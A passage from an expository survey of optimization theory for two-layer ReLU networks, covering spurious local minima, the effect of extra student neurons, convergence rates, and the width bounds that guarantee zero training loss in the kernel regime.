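Adding a neuron of length zero has a similar effect. At the same local minimum, growing the new neuron in the direction of v₁ lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.034 per unit of length.

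### When a split always works

Suppose the teacher has m perpendicular neurons of length 1. Safran and colleagues prove that if a spurious minimum has at most m student neurons, and the lengths of their weight vectors add up to at most m, then at least one of these neurons can be split to produce a saddle, using any share a strictly between 0 and 1. Adding a neuron of length zero to such a minimum also produces a point that is not a local minimum.

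The proof averages λ over all directions u. For student neuron i, the average is

[Σ |wⱼ| sin θ(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σ sin θ(wᵢ, vⱼ)] / (2π|wᵢ|)

where the first sum runs over the other student neurons and the second over the teacher neurons. Choose the longest student neuron. Under the two conditions, the lengths of the others add up to at most m − 1, so the first sum is at most m − 1. The second sum is at least m − 1, because a sine between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, and the squared cosines of the angles to perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. The average is therefore zero or negative. Safran and colleagues show that, unless the minimum is global, it is strictly negative for at least one neuron, so some direction u leads downhill.

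They could not prove that every local minimum meets the condition on lengths. Their general bound for n student neurons is nm, which is too weak for the theorem, so they checked the condition numerically for every matched width from 6 to 100. At each width they ran gradient descent 500 times from standard random weights and 100 times from weights whose lengths added up to about 2m².

Every minimum they found met the condition, usually with lengths that added up to slightly less than m (5.98 in the six-neuron trap). At every minimum, H′ also had a negative eigenvalue for each neuron, so splitting any neuron would have produced a saddle. The check covers only minima that gradient descent reaches, so it is weak evidence about the hidden minima.

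### Which families disappear

A downhill direction can lead to another nearby spurious minimum rather than to zero loss, depending on the family of minima. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, followed three families in networks with d teacher neurons and d inputs. Their results hold for large d and rely partly on numerically computed coefficients.

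| Anti-aligned neurons at matched width | One added neuron | Two added neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimum | saddle |
| d − 1 | minimum | saddle |
| d | saddle | no family with this symmetry |

Gradient descent finds only the family in the first row, and adding one neuron does not remove it. Safran and Shamir's spurious local minimum with eight teacher and nine student neurons has the same symmetry as this family, and two of its student neurons point away from the same teacher neuron. One would expect such a pair if a student neuron pointing away from a teacher neuron split in two, and the halves separated and then settled again.

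For large d, the loss at the new spurious minimum is only slightly lower than at the old one, 0.267/d instead of 0.297/d. (The paper prints both coefficients ten times too large, as its closed form ½ − 2/π² for the old one shows.) But the new minimum is much flatter. Its smallest Hessian eigenvalue is about 0.004 for large d, compared with 0.091 at matched width. It also first appears at eight teacher neurons instead of six.

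Arjevani and Field argue that the spurious minimum is close to losing its stability, and that many saddles approach a minimum as this happens. The set of starting weights that lead to the minimum then shrinks quickly. This would explain why one extra neuron reduces the number of stuck runs so much even though the family of spurious minima still exists.

Adding two neurons turns the family into saddles, with at least d − 2 independent directions leading downhill. Arjevani and Field warn that less symmetric families, which appear as d grows, may remain spurious minima even with two added neurons.

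### New traps with an extra neuron

Huang and colleagues solved their overlap equations again with one extra student neuron. They found no stable solution with a single anti-aligned neuron, consistent with their simulations, none of which ended in such a state. Families with two or more anti-aligned neurons remained. At these minima, the extra neuron has non-zero length and the whole arrangement differs from the one at matched width. Splitting a neuron of a matched-width spurious minimum, or adding a neuron of length zero, does not produce them.

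Huang and colleagues also took a matched-width network at a spurious local minimum, added a neuron with all-zero weights, made small random changes to all the weights, and continued training. Even when the changes were very small, the weights moved away from the minimum, which they did not do at matched width.

Their result seems to contradict that of Arjevani and Field, who prove that a family with one uncovered teacher neuron survives when one student neuron is added. The two results probably count different neurons. The trap with eight teacher and nine student neurons has one uncovered teacher neuron but two anti-aligned student neurons, so counting student neurons puts it in the family with two. On this reading, the state with a single anti-aligned neuron disappears because the added neuron becomes anti-aligned too.

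The theorem of Safran and colleagues is therefore correct but only a partial explanation. It shows that minima of the narrower network stop being minima after a suitable split, but, as they point out, it does not rule out minima that exist only in the wider network. The solutions of Huang and colleagues are such minima, and they account for the runs that still get stuck with one extra neuron and the few that get stuck with two. For some other teachers, traps remain at every student width.

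### What changes around the perfect solutions

Extra neurons also change the loss landscape around the global minima, which can slow training. Safran and colleagues show that when the teacher neurons are perpendicular, the global minima are exactly the networks in which every student neuron is a non-negative multiple of some teacher neuron and the coefficients for each teacher neuron add up to 1.

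At matched width, this leaves only the reordered copies of the teacher. The loss is strongly convex around each copy, meaning it curves upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue there is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. (Safran and colleagues define the loss without the factor of one half but include it in their gradient and Hessian formulas, so this figure needs no conversion.) Gradient descent therefore converges to a copy exponentially fast if it starts close enough and takes small steps.

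With extra neurons, the global minima form a connected set. Safran and colleagues prove that the loss is also not convex around any global minimum without zero-length neurons, which connectedness alone would not imply. Arbitrarily close to each such minimum, there are points where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. The function x²y² is similar. It is zero along both axes, and its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue everywhere off them.

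A weaker property, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, would still guarantee fast convergence. When the lowest loss is zero, it requires that

|∇L|² ≥ 2cL

for some constant c > 0, so that the slope cannot be small while the loss is comparatively large. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate |∇L|², so the condition makes it shrink at least as fast as e^(−2ct). Safran and colleagues prove that this condition also fails near the global minima of a wider student.

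Their counterexample uses the same movement that allows escape from a spurious local minimum. Let two students each have half the weight of a teacher neuron v of length 1, and move them apart by εu and −εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Their combined output then equals the teacher's plus a ridge along the plane v·x = 0. The loss comes only from the square of this ridge and is about 4ε³/(3π). The gradient's length is of order ε², so |∇L|² is of order ε⁴. The ratio |∇L|²/L is therefore of order ε and has no positive lower bound.

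These bad points are rare among random displacements from the minimum. For student networks that divide each teacher neuron equally, Safran and colleagues show that the loss curves upward along the line back to the minimum in most directions. The curvature depends on the sum of the displacements of the student neurons that share a teacher neuron, and it nearly vanishes only if those displacements cancel, which random ones seldom do. But training can still reach the bad points, because it can quickly reduce the sum of the displacements while leaving their differences.

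### How much slower?

Xu and Du (2023) prove in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* that extra student neurons slow convergence when the teacher has a single neuron. The loss falls exponentially with training time t for one student neuron, but only as 1/t³ for two or more. With two or more, gradient descent from small random weights converges to the global minimum at a rate of at least 1/t³ with high probability, and gradient flow from such weights cannot converge faster than that.

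The result requires a small step size, starting lengths that are small compared with the teacher's, and an input dimension that is large compared with the logarithm of the number of students. Under these conditions training has three phases:

- The students turn towards the teacher while they are still short.
- Their combined length along the teacher's direction approaches the teacher's length exponentially fast.
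- The differences between their components perpendicular to the teacher shrink, in proportion to 1/t.

The last phase sets the overall rate. The loss depends strongly on the sum of the perpendicular components but only weakly on their differences. For the two equal students above, gradient flow gives

dε/dt ≈ −(2/π) ε²

so ε is about π/(2t) and the loss is about 1.6/t³. Students that start out identical are an exception. They stay identical and learn as fast as a single neuron, but random weights almost never start that way.

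Two students of this kind take about 120 units of time to reach a loss of 10⁻⁶ and about 12,000 to reach 10⁻¹². A single student, whose loss falls roughly as e⁻ᵗ, takes about 12 units to reach the first level and about 26 to reach the second. The slowdown therefore matters much more for high precision than for an approximate fit.

The slowdown should also be limited on a finite dataset. The two student neurons make errors only on inputs between their switching planes, so the ridge stops affecting the training loss once no training example lies there. Xu and Du's theorem concerns the population loss, where some inputs always lie between the planes.

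The theorem also covers only a single teacher neuron, where extra student neurons aren't needed to avoid traps. For teachers with more neurons, Xu and Du cite a convergence guarantee that applies only when training starts close to a solution. That guarantee doesn't establish how fast a network with one or two extra neurons converges after avoiding the traps.

### Evidence that wider networks train faster

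In practice, wider networks often need fewer training steps. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) links this to conditioning, or how unequal the curvatures of the loss are. The condition number measures this as the largest Hessian eigenvalue divided by the smallest positive one. When it is large, gradient descent needs steps small enough for the most sharply curved direction, so it progresses slowly along the flattest.

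Sareen and colleagues show that splitting a neuron at a perfect solution rescales these curvatures. Suppose the output weights are trainable and a neuron splits into two equal parts, each with input weights half as large and the same output weight. The curvatures along the input weights double, and those along the output weights halve. If an input weight with curvature 1 and an output weight with curvature 4 did not interact, both curvatures would become 2. Equal splits leave the product of the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged but can lower their sum, which makes them more equal. They compare this to preconditioning, the standard technique of rescaling variables to speed up optimization.

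A split can also make conditioning worse, for example if the input weights already have the larger curvatures. So the theorem shows that a wider network can have better-conditioned solutions but, as Sareen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that training finds them.

The evidence about training comes from their experiments. They trained students of increasing width to match a fixed teacher, using ReLU or sigmoid neurons and either SGD or Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. In networks with three hidden layers, the condition number, the largest eigenvalue and the number of steps to convergence all fell as width increased. Conditioning also improved with width in networks with one hidden layer, where the teacher had 8 neurons and the students had 8 to 64, and in networks trained on house prices and on images without a teacher.

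These findings are compatible with the slowdown that Xu and Du proved. The condition number ignores directions with zero curvature, and the slow separation of two students lies in such a direction at the global minimum. The experiments also stopped once the loss fell below 0.00005. In the one-teacher calculation, two students reach that level after about 32 units of time and a single student after about 9, so the 1/t³ law has caused a relatively small delay by then. Better conditioning in larger networks could outweigh that delay.

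Sareen and colleagues mostly compare students that are two, four or eight times as wide as the teacher, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of adding only one or two neurons. With so few extra neurons, the change in which minima are stable explains the higher success rate better than any gain in speed does, because a run that gets stuck in a spurious minimum fails even if it trains quickly.

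## Does enough width remove every trap?

None of Safran and Shamir's runs with two or more extra neurons got stuck, and they conjectured that the loss might have no bad local minima once the student is sufficiently wider than the teacher. That is false for some teachers. In October 2026 Zimmermann and colleagues published a three-neuron teacher whose loss has a spurious local minimum at every student width of three or more. Their example does not settle the question for teachers with perpendicular weight vectors, the kind Safran and Shamir tested, because its inputs are two-dimensional and three vectors in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

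### A trap at every width

The teacher's neurons have length 1 and output weight 1, and they point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. A student of the same width can get stuck here:

| Student neuron | Direction | Length | Teacher neurons on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.4° | 0.604 | 0° and 150° |
| B | 190.1° | 1.391 | 150° and 240° |
| C | 319.9° | 1.000 | 240° and 0° |

Each student neuron points between two teacher neurons instead of along one. Neuron B nearly replaces the two teacher neurons on either side of it, whose sum has length 1.414 and points at 195 degrees. The loss is about 0.0042, compared with 0.97 for a network that always outputs zero, so the trapped student is a good approximation. No small step improves it.

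To prove that a minimum exists there, Zimmermann and colleagues adapted Safran and Shamir's test. They bounded the curvature from below throughout a small box around a computed point, rather than bounding the third derivatives. If the curvature is at least λ everywhere in the box, the slope at the center is at most g, and the nearest face is a distance r from the center, then the box contains exactly one minimum whenever 2g < λr. For the loss multiplied by 2π, λ = 1/16, r = 1/50,000 and g is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

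The loss at that minimum cannot be zero, because the teacher neuron at 0 degrees has its kink along a line where no student neuron has one. Generative AI did much of the work of finding the proofs, and Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified them.

The construction for wider students replaces neuron A with several parallel copies whose lengths add up to 0.604. The curvature that determines whether splitting a neuron lets the loss decrease is positive for neuron A, about 0.057, whereas it was negative for every neuron in the six-neuron trap. Moving two equal halves of A by ε in opposite directions therefore raises the loss by about 0.11ε², and the copies are stable however many there are. The curvature is negative for neurons B and C, so splitting either of them would turn the trap into a saddle.

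At width three the minimum is strict, if each neuron is described by its direction and the product of its output weight and length. In wider students it is flat, because moving length from one copy of A to another doesn't change the output. The flat part leads out of the trap. Moving all of one copy's length to another leaves a neuron of length zero, and growing that neuron towards the teacher neuron at 240 degrees lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.015 per unit of length. Gradient descent doesn't take this route, because the gradient is zero all along the flat part.

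The theorem shows that the trap exists at every width. It doesn't say how often training from random weights ends there.

### Why the extra neurons become copies

Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a limit on what extra neurons can do. With two-dimensional inputs and a teacher of m neurons, the neurons of a student with positive output weights point in at most 2m distinct directions at any critical point, which is six for the teacher above. If a student of 100 neurons stops at a critical point, many of its neurons must therefore be parallel. Merging parallel neurons leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero, so the 100-neuron student can stop only at functions where a six-neuron student could also stop.

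The proof looks at how the loss would respond to one more neuron. Let F(γ) be 2π times the rate at which the loss changes as a new neuron grows from zero length in direction γ. At a critical point, F and its slope are both zero at every student direction. The formula for the average product of two ReLU neurons also gives

F″(γ) + F(γ) = 2W(γ), with W(γ) = Σ sᵢ |sin(γ − θᵢ)| − Σ tₖ |sin(γ − βₖ)|

where sᵢ and θᵢ are the lengths and angles of the student neurons, and tₖ and βₖ those of the teacher neurons.

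Consider the gap between two neighboring student directions. F and its slope vanish at both ends, so integrating by parts shows that W, multiplied by any sine wave, integrates to zero over the gap. A function that changed sign only once could not satisfy this. Unless W is zero throughout, it must change sign at least twice, so a stretch where W is positive ends in every gap. To come back down to zero quickly enough, W has to bend downwards somewhere in that stretch, and it bends downwards only at a teacher direction or directly opposite one. There are at most 2m such places, and the count carries over to the student directions. (Gaps wider than 180 degrees and gaps where W is zero need a little more care.)

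The limit is exact for odd m ≥ 3. For example, if three teacher neurons of length 2 point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, six student neurons of length 1 can point toward and away from those corners. Since 2 max(0, z) = max(0, z) + max(0, −z) + z, and the three corner vectors sum to zero, the student matches the teacher exactly with six directions.

### Adding a linear connection

Width alone does not remove this trap, but a small change to the network does. Suppose the student's output also includes a trained linear term b·x, which connects the input directly to the output. Because max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, every ReLU network is a network of absolute values plus a linear function. Under Gaussian inputs the two parts contribute separately to the loss, since one is even in x and the other is odd. With all output weights equal to 1, the ordinary loss is

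L = L_abs + ⅛ |Σ wᵢ − Σ vₖ|²

where L_abs is the loss of the absolute-value parts alone. With the linear term, it becomes

L = L_abs + ½ |b − b*|²

where b* is the value of b that exactly corrects the mismatch between the linear parts.

In the ordinary network, the linear mismatch contributes the same gradient to every neuron. At the three-neuron trap, the mismatch accounts for only about 3% of the loss, but its gradient cancels the gradient of L_abs. Once b can absorb the mismatch, that cancellation ends and the student can keep improving.

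Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum is then an exact fit, under these conditions:

- The loss is the population loss, with Gaussian inputs in any number of dimensions.
- Both networks have one hidden layer, one output and no constant terms.
- The teacher's output weights are positive and its weight vectors all lie in one plane. It may have a linear term of its own.
- The student is at least as wide as the teacher, and its linear term is trained without restriction.
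- No student neuron has an input weight vector of zero, and the student's output weights are non-negative at the minimum in question.

An absolute value does not distinguish w from −w, so only the line through each neuron matters. The proof is by contradiction and starts from a minimum with positive loss. All the student neurons must then lie in the teacher's plane and have positive output weights. No two neurons can share a line, because separating them would lower the loss. There must be a teacher line between any two neighboring student lines, so the teacher has at least as many lines as the student. This is impossible if the student is wider.

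If the widths are equal, student and teacher lines alternate around the circle. The loss then curves downwards along a path that rotates all the student neurons in the same direction, by suitable amounts and with suitable changes in length. The AI-assisted proof search produced the inequality behind this step. Repeated attempts to turn it into a readable argument failed, and the full argument appears only in the Lean version.

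Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that their result holds even if the teacher's weight vectors do not lie in a plane. If so, a linear connection would also remove the traps that arise when the teacher has six or more neurons with perpendicular weight vectors. Their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, and they know of no way to extend it to higher dimensions. The proof also does not show that gradient descent converges, because it does not cover the path of training.

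The result carries over to finite datasets in a limited form. For any fixed radius r, if the training inputs resemble a Gaussian sample closely enough, every minimum that has non-negative output weights and is the lowest point within distance r has zero training loss. The required closeness depends on r. Minima that are lowest only within a smaller neighborhood may still be spurious.

### What width guarantees on a finite dataset

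For a finite training set of N examples, the natural measure of width is the number of neurons or weights relative to N. The theorems for this case give guarantees that sound alike but differ in strength.

| Guarantee | What it excludes | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| No spurious valley | Weights from which every path to a global minimum climbs | Flat local minima where the gradient is zero |
| No strict spurious minimum | Points lower than everything around them, but not global minima | Flat local minima, including those at the bottom of a valley |
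| Few bad regions | Spurious minima in most activation patterns | Spurious minima in the remaining patterns |

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, define a valley as a connected piece of the set of weights with loss at most some level c. A valley is spurious if it contains no global minimum. If there are no spurious valleys, a path leads from any starting weights to a global minimum without the loss rising. This rules out strict spurious minima, but the guarantee is weak for ReLU networks with trainable output weights, because rescaling already makes nearly all their minima flat in some direction.

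A local minimum does not always lie in a valley. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) points out that Safran and Shamir's minima lie in valleys, because the Hessian there is positive definite. The three-neuron trap also lies in a valley at width three, but not in wider students, where the flat route leads out. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) calls such flat areas "plateaus".

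Venturi and colleagues prove that a network trained on N examples has no spurious valleys if it has at least N neurons and both layers are trained. The loss can be any convex function of the output, and the activation any continuous function. If the neurons' outputs on the examples are varied enough, changing the output weights alone can produce the best possible fit. The loss is convex in those weights, so it never increases along a straight path to that fit. If the outputs are not varied enough, some neuron is redundant. The others can take over its contribution without changing the network's output, and its input weights can then change without affecting the loss until it adds something the others can't.

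This is compatible with Yun and colleagues' result that spurious minima as bad as the best linear fit exist at every width. Their minima are flat, and the way out crosses a long region of constant loss. The same is true of the two-neuron traps in the two-point dataset, where gradient descent from small weights gets stuck half the time.

The guarantee also requires a finite dataset. Venturi and colleagues show that for ReLU networks of any fixed width, with inputs of two or more dimensions, some data distribution produces valleys whose lowest point is arbitrarily far above the global minimum. These valleys have positive volume, so random starting weights can land in them.

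They also show that such valleys are usually shallow when the starting weights are random. If the target function is regular enough, then with high probability there is a path from the starting weights along which the loss never increases and ends within about 1/n of the lowest loss any function can achieve, where n is the width and logarithmic factors are ignored. This path changes only the output weights, and they expect ordinary training of both layers to need fewer neurons in practice.

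### Counting the bad regions

Each activation pattern corresponds to a region of weights. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) ask what fraction of these regions can contain a spurious minimum. They mainly use the Jacobian, the matrix of how the network's output on each example changes with each weight. The gradient of the loss is this matrix applied to the list of errors. If the Jacobian has rank N, the gradient can be zero only if all N errors are zero, so any smooth critical point in that region is a global minimum.

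For almost every dataset, the Jacobian provably has rank N in all but a small fraction ε of activation patterns, provided there are at least N input weights and the width is at least of order log(N/(εd)), where d is the input dimension. The guarantee applies to critical points at which no output weight is zero.

This result is limited because it counts patterns that cannot occur. Ten examples in the plane allow each neuron only 20 of 1,024 patterns, so even a tiny fraction of all patterns could include every pattern that occurs. The count is informative when d is at least N, because then every pattern can occur for typical data.

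For one-dimensional inputs and neurons with constant terms, Karhadkar and colleagues can list the activation patterns that occur. Each neuron is active on all the examples to one side of a threshold, which gives 2N possible patterns per neuron. The Jacobian has full rank if the neurons cover enough different thresholds, so finding a sufficient width is like the coupon collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every kind of coupon. A width of 2N ln(N/ε) is enough for all but a fraction ε of the regions. With ten examples and ε = 1%, that is 139 neurons, whereas Venturi and colleagues need only ten to rule out valleys for the same dataset. Karhadkar and colleagues extend their result to minima at kinks. They also show that all but a fraction ε of the regions contain global minima if the network has at least 2N ln(2N/ε) neurons with positive output weights and as many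 with negative ones.

Regions differ in size, and random weights are more likely to land in large ones, so Karhadkar and colleagues also measure volume. For one-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1 that are at least φ apart, and weights and constants between −1 and 1, a width of (4/φ) ln(N/ε) makes the Jacobian full rank on all but a fraction ε of the volume. With ε = 0.01, the bound for ten evenly spaced inputs is 125 neurons, but it rises to about 2,800 if two of them are only 0.01 apart. Nearby inputs are harder to tell apart because few neurons have a kink between them.

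Their simulations with random Gaussian inputs support the same conclusion in higher dimensions. The width needed for random starting weights to give a full-rank Jacobian grew in proportion to N, and it grew more slowly when the inputs had more dimensions. When the input dimension grew along with N, the required width stayed constant.

Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, study two-class problems with Gaussian inputs, using the squared loss and ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons. They call a region of weight space bad if it contains a smooth local minimum that misclassifies more than a fixed fraction of the examples, and good if it contains a global minimum that classifies them all correctly. As the number of examples N grows, the volume of the bad regions becomes exponentially small relative to that of the good ones, with high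 probability over the data. The result requires the input dimension d to grow faster than √N but no faster than N, and the width to stay below N but exceed N log⁴N/d.

These conditions describe a limit and do not give a usable width for ordinary datasets. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 inputs, N log⁴N/d is about 220,000, which is more than N. The experiments are more encouraging. Soudry and Hoffer trained ReLU networks to sort images into two groups, with about as many weights as examples. A network with 16 neurons correctly classified all 50,000 examples from CIFAR, a collection of small color photographs. One with 89 neurons did the same for 70,000 handwritten digits, and one with 105 neurons had a 0.1% error on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet.

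Even so, the small volume of the bad regions does not guarantee that training avoids them. The volume determines how likely random weights are to start in the same region as a bad minimum, but training can cross into that region from elsewhere. Soudry and Hoffer acknowledge that a bad minimum in a tiny region could attract runs from an exponentially larger set of starting weights. To close this gap, they suggest proving that the tiny regions usually contain no bad minimum, or bounding the set of starting weights from which training reaches one.

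## When is zero training loss guaranteed for a very wide network?

On a finite dataset, gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) proved this for shallow ReLU networks with the squared loss. The proof tracks the weights during training rather than measuring the size of the bad regions of the loss landscape, and shows that a very wide network reaches zero loss before any neuron's weights have moved far from where they started.

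### How the errors shrink

The network has n neurons, and the dataset has N examples whose inputs all have length 1:

f(x) = (1/√n) (a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙ·x))

Each output weight aᵢ is fixed at +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training changes only the input weights, which start as independent standard Gaussian draws.

Because the signs are random, the sum of n terms is typically of order √n. The factor 1/√n therefore keeps the initial output at about the same size, roughly 0.7, at every width. It also divides each neuron's gradient by √n, so during training each neuron moves by an amount of order 1/√n. That movement changes the output by about 1/n, and the changes from all n neurons add up to a change of order 1.

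Du and colleagues follow the errors instead of the weights. Let r be the list of errors, with rₖ = f(xₖ) − yₖ. Under gradient flow,

dr/dt = −Hr

where H is an N × N matrix with entries

Hⱼₖ = (xⱼ·xₖ) × (share of neurons active on both xⱼ and xₖ)

An error on xₖ moves the weights of every neuron active on xₖ along the direction of xₖ. This also changes the output on xⱼ if any of those neurons is active on xⱼ and the two inputs are not perpendicular.

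H equals the Jacobian times its transpose, so it has no negative eigenvalues. The squared length of the gradient is r·Hr, which is at least λ|r|² when the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ. If that bound holds throughout training, the squared error |r|² falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt). A positive λ also means the Jacobian has full rank, the condition Karhadkar and colleagues use to rule out smooth spurious minima.

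The traps on small datasets violate this condition. If no neuron is active on some example, that example's row of H is zero. If both neurons are active on all three inputs in the plane, the entries of H are just the products xⱼ·xₖ, so H has rank at most two.

Random weights avoid both problems in a wide network, because different neurons are active on different sets of examples. As the width grows, the entries of H at the start of training approach

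cos θ (π − θ) / 2π

where θ is the angle between xⱼ and xₖ, as Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write it. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of this limiting matrix. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

Some condition like this is necessary. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(2x) = 2f(x), so it cannot output 1 on both x and 2x. Appending a 1 to every input fixes this, because two different inputs are then never parallel.

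### Two inputs 60 degrees apart

Two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have dot product x₁·x₂ = ½, and a third of random neurons are active on both. In a very wide network, the diagonal entries of H are ½ and the others are ½ × ⅓ = 1/6.

The eigenvalues are ½ + 1/6 = 2/3 and ½ − 1/6 = 1/3, so the sum of the two errors shrinks as e^(−2t/3) and their difference shrinks as e^(−t/3). If the network starts equally far below both targets, reducing the errors a hundredfold takes about 6.9 units of time. If it starts too high on one example and too low on the other by the same amount, it takes about 13.8. Neurons active on both inputs speed up training in the first case, because each correction also reduces the other error, but slow it in the second.

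The imbalance gets much worse when the inputs are close together. At 6 degrees the eigenvalues are about 0.981 and 0.019, so the difference shrinks about 50 times more slowly than the sum. Only one neuron in thirty is active on exactly one of the two inputs.

The same holds for larger datasets, with one speed for each eigenvector of H. Arora and colleagues show that, with small starting weights and a large enough width, the loss after k steps of size h is close to ½|(I − hH)ᵏy|², where y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix. For pairs of classes from CIFAR and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the true labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues but random labels do not, which explains why networks take longer to fit random labels.

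### Why H hardly changes

If H stayed exactly constant, the errors would shrink to zero for any targets. The theorem of Du and colleagues shows that it stays close enough. Suppose λ₀ is positive, the targets are bounded, and the width is at least of order

N⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, gradient flow satisfies

|r(t)|² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) |r(0)|²

Optimization researchers call this a linear rate because the logarithm of the loss falls at least linearly over time. The exponent is half of what a constant H would give, since the proof allows the smallest eigenvalue of H to fall by up to half.

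The proof first shows that, at random initialization, a width of order (N²/λ₀²) log(N/δ) already brings H close enough to its limit that the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least ¾λ₀.

Small changes to the weights barely change H, because H depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which examples. If a neuron's weight vector w moves by at most R, the neuron can switch between active and inactive on an example x only if w·x was initially within R of zero. Since w·x is initially a standard Gaussian, the probability of this is at most 0.8R. So when R is a small multiple of δλ₀/N², the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above ½λ₀ with high probability.

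The errors also limit how far the weights can move. A neuron's speed is at most √(N/n) |r|, and |r| shrinks exponentially as long as H keeps its eigenvalue. Adding up the speed over all time gives a total distance of at most

2√N |r(0)| / (λ₀√n)

(The paper prints this bound without the factor of 2, which makes no difference to the theorem because its constants are unspecified.)

Each of the last two steps assumes the conclusion of the other, so we can consider the first moment at which some neuron has moved by R. Until then, the lower bound on H's smallest eigenvalue holds, so every neuron has moved by at most the distance above. If the network is wide enough to make that distance smaller than R, no neuron ever moves by R. This requires a width of order N⁵|r(0)|²/(λ₀⁴δ²). With high probability, |r(0)|² is at most of order N/δ, which gives the stated bound.

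A similar theorem holds for gradient descent if the step size h is at most of order λ₀/N². Each step then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − hλ₀/2. Training both layers increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor.

Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with random targets. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, a smaller share of activations flipped, and the maximum distance any neuron moved was smaller.

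The spurious minima that Yun and colleagues constructed for every width still exist under the theorem. But the bound on each neuron implies that the full weight vector moves by at most 2√N |r(0)|/λ₀ at any width, while its initial length is about √(nd) for inputs of dimension d. A very wide network therefore nearly always has a global minimum close to its random starting point, and gradient descent converges to it.

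This is the kernel regime, also known as lazy training. While the activation patterns stay as they were at the start, the network's output is linear in its weights, so training works like a kernel method. Such a method fits a linear model to fixed features and depends on the inputs only through a measure of similarity between them, given here by the formula for H. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler described the same behavior in 2018 for infinitely wide networks with smooth activations and named the matrix the neural tangent kernel. The regime requires starting weights that are not too small. According to Arora and colleagues, making them ten times smaller multiplies the width in the theorem by 100.

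### How the required width fell

The original bound is impractically large. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart and δ = 0.1, N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) is about five million, before multiplying by the unspecified constant. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds to keep the proof clean, and they expected others to improve the result.

*Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) states its condition in terms of the number of weights, nd, instead of the number of neurons, n. For random inputs of length 1 and a smooth activation such as softplus, gradient descent converges to zero loss if √(nd) ≥ CN, where N is the number of examples and C is a constant. The number of weights must therefore be at least a constant multiple of N². For ReLU, whose slope jumps when a neuron switches on, the guarantee requires √(nd) ≥ CN²/d, or a width of order N⁴/d³.

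*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) tracks only the output of the last hidden layer, not H or the activations. This output is easier to control because ReLU never enlarges a change in its input. The proof needs only one wide layer in a deep ReLU network, with a width that is linear, quadratic or cubic in N depending on the initialization. Earlier proofs for deep networks needed every hidden layer to have a width of order N⁸.

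These theorems make different assumptions, so Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, restated them for the same setting, a shallow ReLU network with squared loss and random inputs of length 1. Razborov also improved the bound by separating two ways the network could leave the kernel regime. Too many activations could flip in total, which a width above N⁴/d⁴ prevents, or the flips could concentrate on a few examples, which a width above N prevents.

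| Result for shallow ReLU networks | Width, ignoring constants and logarithms | With N = 10,000 and d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | N⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | N⁴/d³ | 10 million |
| Nguyen, both layers trained | N² | 100 million |
| Razborov | the larger of N and N⁴/d⁴ | 10,000 |
| As many weights as examples | N/d | 10 |

The last row marks the point below which a network generally has too few weights to fit arbitrary targets, and is not a theorem. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, gradient descent fitted the data once the number of weights exceeded the number of examples by a constant factor. Razborov's experiments also suggest that convergence could be proved for widths almost as small as N/d.

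Progress on the general case has been slow since then. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash et al., 2026) compares existing proofs for networks with ordinary scaling. The best shallow bound it lists dates from 2021 and requires the number of weights to be of order N^(5/3), and the best deep bound requires a width of order N². The paper's own theorem covers smooth activations and training with added noise. It needs more width, of order N² for shallow networks and N³ for deep ones, but it doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values. The smallest eigenvalue of H stays bounded away from zero even though H can change.

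The table also treats λ₀ as a constant, which is reasonable for random inputs if the dimension grows along with the dataset. In a fixed dimension, λ₀ tends to zero as the dataset grows, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*. For example, N inputs spread evenly over a half circle are about π/N apart. The two-input formula then shows that λ₀ is at most of order 1/N, so N⁶/λ₀⁴ grows at least as fast as N¹⁰. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) drops the requirement that λ₀ be positive, but its guarantee is about error on new data, not zero training loss.

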